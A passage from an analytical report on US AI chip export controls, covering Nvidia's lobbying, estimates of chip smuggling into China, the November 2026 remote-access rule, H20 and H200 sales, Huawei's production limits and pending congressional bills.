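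Nvidia got what it wanted, but it is unclear how much its lobbying mattered. Foreign governments had also protested, and the administration was negotiating deals abroad. Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement. That week Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The country cap would have allowed a tenth of that number over three years. About four fifths of the chips were meant for American companies, which could have sought approved status under the old rule, but the cap would still have complicated the talks.

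During the 18 months it took to replace the abandoned rule, companies were unsure which earlier restrictions still applied, because the rule had rewritten some of them. Since 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary, even one operating outside China. BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that this requirement was still in force (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

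### How many chips were reaching China?

"There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," Huang told reporters in Taipei a few days after the rescission, pointing out that Nvidia's newest system weighed nearly two tons. But Nvidia's chips also came in much smaller servers, and there was already some evidence of diversion. In February, prosecutors in Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, though the charges did not establish that the servers had reached China.

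Estimates of the total vary widely because smuggled sales aren't publicly reported. Quartz reported in July 2025 that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips. The Financial Times then found, from sales contracts and company documents, that $1 billion worth had reached China in the three months after the April 2025 restrictions. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* notes that these included the B200, which is more powerful than anything Nvidia could legally sell there. At an assumed $50,000 each, $1 billion would buy 20,000 chips.

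Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most useful estimate of the number of diverted chips. It counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI's median estimate was 660,000, with 90% confidence that the total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median represents as much computing power as more than 300 clusters like the one DeepSeek used to train V3.

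Epoch AI says the documented 300,000 equal about a quarter of the compute China acquired legally or made itself, which implies that those sources supplied about 1.2 million. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips brings the total to nearly 1.9 million, about a third of it smuggled. The smuggled share would be a fifth at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a larger total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, partly because it includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely. On that estimate, smuggled chips would be a smaller share, perhaps a quarter, but China would be getting more of its compute from abroad in other ways.

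In 2025 Huang said that Chinese AI had kept advancing without Nvidia's best chips, and also that nobody was diverting them. If Chinese developers had several hundred thousand smuggled chips, some of that progress may have depended on Nvidia, which would weaken his wider argument. Smuggling on that scale would also mean that the controls had reduced China's compute by less than their supporters intended.

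### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

The dispute centres on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider that rents out Nvidia chips. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Nvidia said it had made its own inquiry, visited several Megaspeed sites and found no reason to believe any products had been diverted.

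Huang's testimony on 3 December 2026 made Nvidia's public statement that it had no reason to suspect diversion look less complete. He told senators that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspecting its data centres, and that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's inspectors see some of the boxes (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia had therefore already cut off the customer over concerns from its own inspections when it made the statement.

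Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying about diversion. "It was not a lie," he replied, and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. But he told the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

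The two answers are compatible, since other companies could have done the smuggling. They are narrower than the denial of May 2025. In his written statement, Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them. That statement could be true even if customers did divert chips to China, because it covers only what Nvidia believed. No public finding has established that Megaspeed diverted chips, and Huang said Nvidia would keep investigating and cooperate with the government.

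### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the long-promised replacement rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Unusually, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The rule mainly targets remote access. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips never enter China, so rules about shipping them were poorly suited to such cases.

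Suppliers now need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one, and the rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after it has received the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use are exempt. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

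The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). American companies operating there are exempt if they report monthly. The rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

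| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips need a licence | Every country, with exceptions | Countries covered by earlier rules, plus five more |
| Caps | By country and by approved operator | No country caps |
| Renting chips to Chinese companies | Limits aimed at training the most advanced models | Licence above about 760 H100s, with an exemption for recommendation systems |
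| Closed model weights | Licence from 10^26 operations | No control |
| Enforcement | None | From 19 November 2026 |

All five added countries were in the middle group of the 2025 rule. The Trump administration has therefore returned to licensing sales to some of the countries that the abandoned rule would have covered, and it has gone further than that rule on remote access. But the new rule does not cover India, Poland or Switzerland, which addresses one of the industry's better objections. A Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s in Singapore is a more obvious risk than a Polish company buying them.

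### Bad controls or bad enforcement?

Critics of the controls can argue that leaks on this scale are unavoidable. AI chips pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies in many countries, and a ban raises the price Chinese buyers will pay, which makes smuggling more profitable. Washington tightened the rules repeatedly after 2022, yet smuggled chips may have supplied a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. Each attempt to close a gap also adds paperwork for honest buyers.

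Supporters reply that the government hardly tried to enforce the rules. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Nvidia has since developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips and detect smuggling, and has created the post of chief compliance officer, but Huang presented these to the Senate as recent steps. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government would have to work together. Anthropic had made a similar argument when it asked for more enforcement money.

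Even leaky controls can keep out a lot of chips. Huang expected China to spend $50 billion on AI chips in 2026. At an assumed $30,000 per H100-equivalent, that would buy about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, two and a half times Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025. The comparison is rough, because the $50 billion includes sales by Chinese suppliers and the price of compute keeps falling. But it suggests that smuggling replaced only part of what Chinese companies would have bought from Nvidia in an open market.

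The case for better enforcement is the more convincing of the two, mainly because some fairly basic measures came so late. But the 2025 rule might not have solved the problem, because many of the smuggled chips had probably reached China before companies would have had to comply with it, and BIS would have needed far more staff to police a worldwide licensing system. The new rule focuses on fewer countries, so it should be easier to enforce, but it is only weeks old and there is no evidence yet of its effect on smuggling.

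## The H20 and H200: whether selling chips to China holds back Huawei

Huang says every chip Nvidia sells in China keeps a customer on American technology and takes an order away from Huawei. Nvidia's legal sales are the most direct test of this claim. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington stopped sales of the H20, allowed them again, and then licensed the much stronger H200. Beijing discouraged or blocked purchases for most of that time, so Nvidia sold far less than Washington allowed.

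### From the H20 ban to the Hong Kong stockpile

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result, which was less than it had forecast because it could reuse some of the materials. H20 sales brought in $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 27 April, and Nvidia said the licence requirement had stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion worth.

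Huang lobbied for a reversal, and in mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that America should sell enough chips for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". In August Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Lawyers doubted this was legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

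China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials urged companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October. In October Huang said the company was "100% out of China" and that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

Zero was a fair description of new sales at that moment, but not of sales in 2025 as a whole. The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia supplied 55% of the roughly four million AI cards sold in China that year, and that Chinese companies supplied 41%, with about half of that coming from Huawei. IDC counted weak and strong cards alike, so its figures are a poor measure of computing power.

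Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025 in return for 25% of the proceeds. On 13 January 2026 BIS began to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Sellers had to show that exports would not delay American orders and that China would get no more than half as many of the chips as American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips. Because they come from Taiwan, bringing them to the United States for testing solved a legal problem by letting the government charge its 25% as an import tariff.

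Deliveries started only in August 2026, when ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company was understood to have an American licence for up to 100,000 H200s, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reported that Nvidia still forecast no revenue from China's data-centre market. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of chips to that market in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, and a 25% tariff on the full price would have raised $600 million.

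AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that a far larger number, about 600,000 H200s, had got stuck in Hong Kong, citing two people familiar with the matter. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since 600,000 chips would cost about $18 billion at the same price. Nvidia may not have counted them all as Chinese sales, other companies may have bought some of them first, or the sources may have got the number wrong.

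When Nvidia stopped shipping these chips to China in November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, Reuters reported. If the stockpile is close to the reported size, it would be enough to explain the halt.

### What each chip is good for

Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions. The 950PR is meant for processing prompts and for recommendation systems, and the 950DT is meant for generating answers and for training. Huawei announced the Ascend figures below in September 2025.

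| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

TPP and the links between chips matter most for training. The H200's TPP is almost seven times the H20's and twice that of either Ascend. A Chinese company that wanted to train a large model would gain little from H20s and a great deal from H200s.

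Memory bandwidth matters more for running a finished model, and memory size determines how much of the model fits on one chip. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers occupies 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it to write each token for a single user. The H20 can do that at most 57 times a second, the H200 69 times and the 950PR only 23 times. The H20 therefore writes two and a half times as fast as the 950PR, despite having less than a third of its TPP. Real servers handle many users at once, which makes calculation speed more important and narrows the H20's advantage.

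So the H20 was a better product than one would expect from its TPP, and the decision to allow it mattered more once reasoning models began to generate thousands of tokens before answering. The H200 beats every other chip in the table on both TPP and bandwidth, which gave supporters of the controls more reason to object to it and Huang more reason to think that Chinese companies would choose it over an Ascend.

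### Huawei's factories are the limit for now

The main reply to Huang is that Nvidia's sales mostly add to China's compute as long as Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. If Chinese companies want 100 chips a year and Huawei can make 30, Nvidia could sell them 50 and Huawei would still sell everything it made. Huawei would lose orders to Nvidia only if it could make more than 50 chips a year. The reply therefore depends on whether Huawei is really short of capacity.

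Huawei's chip production has two bottlenecks. The first is manufacturing. Huawei relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. SMIC instead uses older machines to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips. The second is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Huawei has since designed its own for the Ascend 950, but Chinese suppliers still have to learn to make it in quantity.

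In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. He did not explain how BIS got the figure, and he warned against complacency because China was catching up quickly. IDC later put Huawei's 2025 shipments at 812,000, so Kessler's number was a poor guide to how many Ascends Chinese customers would get. Part of the difference may come from old stock, since CSIS had reported that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Chips made from those dies would add to Huawei's shipments even if Chinese factories could not produce more.

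Estimates of Huawei's output for 2026 are higher but still small compared with Nvidia's. Reuters reported in March that Huawei aimed to ship about 750,000 of the 950PR that year, equal to about 380,000 H200s by TPP. Bloomberg reported an earlier plan for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies, which would equal about 600,000 H200s if Huawei put two dies in each chip, as it did in the previous model, the 910C. The Hong Kong stockpile alone would match or exceed a year of Huawei's planned output.

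In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei would make about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He multiplied the chip performance in Huawei's published plans by estimates of its production. Huawei's output grows in his projection, but Nvidia's grows faster. The forecast is sensitive to how many working chips SMIC gets from each wafer, which outsiders have to guess.

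Prices in China also suggest a shortage. By late October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier, one person told Reuters. That is roughly $110,000 a chip. Buyers would be unlikely to pay so much if they could get enough Huawei Ascend chips that did the same job. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) describes a Reuters review that found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips.

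In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same energy. One site is weak evidence of China's total capacity, which ChinaTalk estimated at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The 80,000 or so H200s that Nvidia sold in the autumn would add about 3% to that total, and the Hong Kong stockpile about 21%.

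The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had worried about far larger sales. Its paper *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) projected how much of the AI compute produced in 2026 would go to the United States and how much to China. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China, depending on the number format used to measure the newest chips. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The lower figure assumes enormous Chinese demand and no effective cap. Sales have come nowhere near that level, mainly because Beijing did not let the chips in.

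### Over several years, Huang has a better case

A chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so its owners need to expect customers before they commit. Without Nvidia in the market, Chinese manufacturers can count on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent even while their chips are worse than Nvidia's. Those orders pay for new production lines, and engineers learn to reduce defects as they make more chips. An export ban could therefore raise Huawei's output considerably by 2030, even if it adds nothing this year.

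The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. By December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek also released the code, so other companies can use it instead of writing their own. This is the best evidence so far for Huang's platform argument, since a leading developer is writing software that makes Ascend more useful to others, as developers once did for CUDA. But the code is for running models, which is easier to move to new hardware than training.

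Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These orders could fall through, as H20 orders did. But the companies were willing to spend heavily even on weaker Nvidia hardware, so the switch to Huawei is less complete than Huang's "zero" suggests.

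A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, but over two or three years its tighter limit is probably the supply of lithography machines and memory. Extra money eases that shortage only as far as Chinese engineers can replace equipment that foreign suppliers are not allowed to sell them. The Chinese state has also shown that it will pay for factories whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Huang's warning deserves more weight over ten years, because steady orders could help remove the equipment limit in that time.

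Chinese AI developers and Chinese chipmakers have different interests in US chip sales. After Huang resigned in November 2026, analysts quoted by Ng (2026), in *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?*, expected more pressure on AI companies in the short term but thought the shock could speed up chip development in China. It is difficult for one US policy to both slow the developers now and deny the chipmakers customers later.

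### Beijing's refusals are awkward for both sides

According to The Information, Chinese officials told companies in July 2026 that they could apply to buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200s for training models, and total approvals might stay below 200,000. The officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running models. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

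Beijing let in enough Nvidia chips to help with the work that Huawei's Ascend chips do badly and reserved much of the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers, which weakens Huang's claim that American sales hold Huawei back. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), says Beijing prefers building demand for its own industry to relying on better American hardware. If he is right, a licence from Washington can add to China's computing power, but Huawei will lose few orders because Beijing will cut imports first.

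Huang can answer that the controls caused the refusals. Chinese officials had discouraged H20 purchases in 2024, yet companies kept buying until Washington cut them off in April 2025. When sales became legal again, almost nobody bought. Customers will look for another supplier if theirs has just stopped deliveries for political reasons, and Lutnick's remark about addiction probably made them more wary. This is a good argument against switching the ban on and off, but a weaker one for selling H200s now, since the lost trust may not come back.

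Supporters of the controls also have to explain why Beijing would leave 600,000 American chips in Hong Kong if, as they say, such chips are vital to Chinese AI. Beijing may be willing to accept slower progress in AI for a few years in exchange for an independent chip industry. Or it may know that its companies can get compute elsewhere, through smuggling or data centres abroad. The reported condition that most licensed H200s stay outside the mainland fits the second explanation, since Chinese developers could train models on Nvidia chips in another country while Huawei kept its customers at home.

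If that was the plan, the remote-access rule of November 2026 may limit Chinese AI more than the H200 licences helped it. It would also push Beijing to decide how much it wants the chips in Hong Kong.

### What the controls cost American firms

In 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, published two reports on the harm to American firms. *Backfire* estimated that the restrictions on Huawei that began in 2019 cost American companies about $33 billion in sales from 2021 to 2024. Much of this concerned phones and telecoms equipment, so it is only indirect evidence about AI chips.

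ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* modelled a complete loss of the Chinese market for American semiconductor firms. It estimated that sales would fall by $77 billion in the first year and that the industry would lose more than 80,000 jobs. Assuming that companies would cut research as their revenue fell, it also estimated that research spending would drop by about $14 billion, or 24%. The estimates apply only if trade stops in all kinds of chips, which is much more than the AI controls require, and if companies don't find other buyers.

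Nvidia found other buyers. Its revenue rose from $44.1 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $57.0 billion in the quarter to October, when it sold almost no H20s. Technopolis News reported that in November 2026 the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new remote-access rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue the following year, but that Kress said unfilled orders for newer chips would protect overall sales. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, losing China mainly deprives it of the chance to raise prices or expand faster. The loss would be much more serious in a downturn, and it may already be hurting smaller American chip firms that don't have customers waiting.

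### Other American companies wanted the chips

Some other technology companies disagreed with Nvidia about the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Microsoft publicly supported the bill, Amazon told Senate staff that it did too, and Anthropic backed it. Nvidia said the bill addressed a shortage that did not exist, and Huang called it worse than the AI Diffusion Rule.

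Each company's position matched its interests. Microsoft and Amazon buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips and would have moved ahead of Chinese rivals in the queue, while Nvidia wanted as many bidders as possible. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it in December. Jim Banks, the Republican senator who sponsored it, told Huang at the hearing a year later that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

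Congress is now close to passing something stricter. Nvidia and its American rival AMD were still lobbying to soften or remove the new chip measures in September 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. The revelations about Huang's affair then made them more likely to pass, lawmakers told Reuters, for *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott became the last of the leaders whose approval was needed to agree to attach three bills to the defence bill for 2027, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

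- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or stock checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

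Neither chamber has yet voted on the final package, which would leave case-by-case licences for the H200 in place, so Nvidia could resume shipments if Washington and Beijing both agreed. The MATCH Act may matter more to Huawei than either chip bill, because it targets the machines that Chinese factories need to make more chips and meet guaranteed demand.
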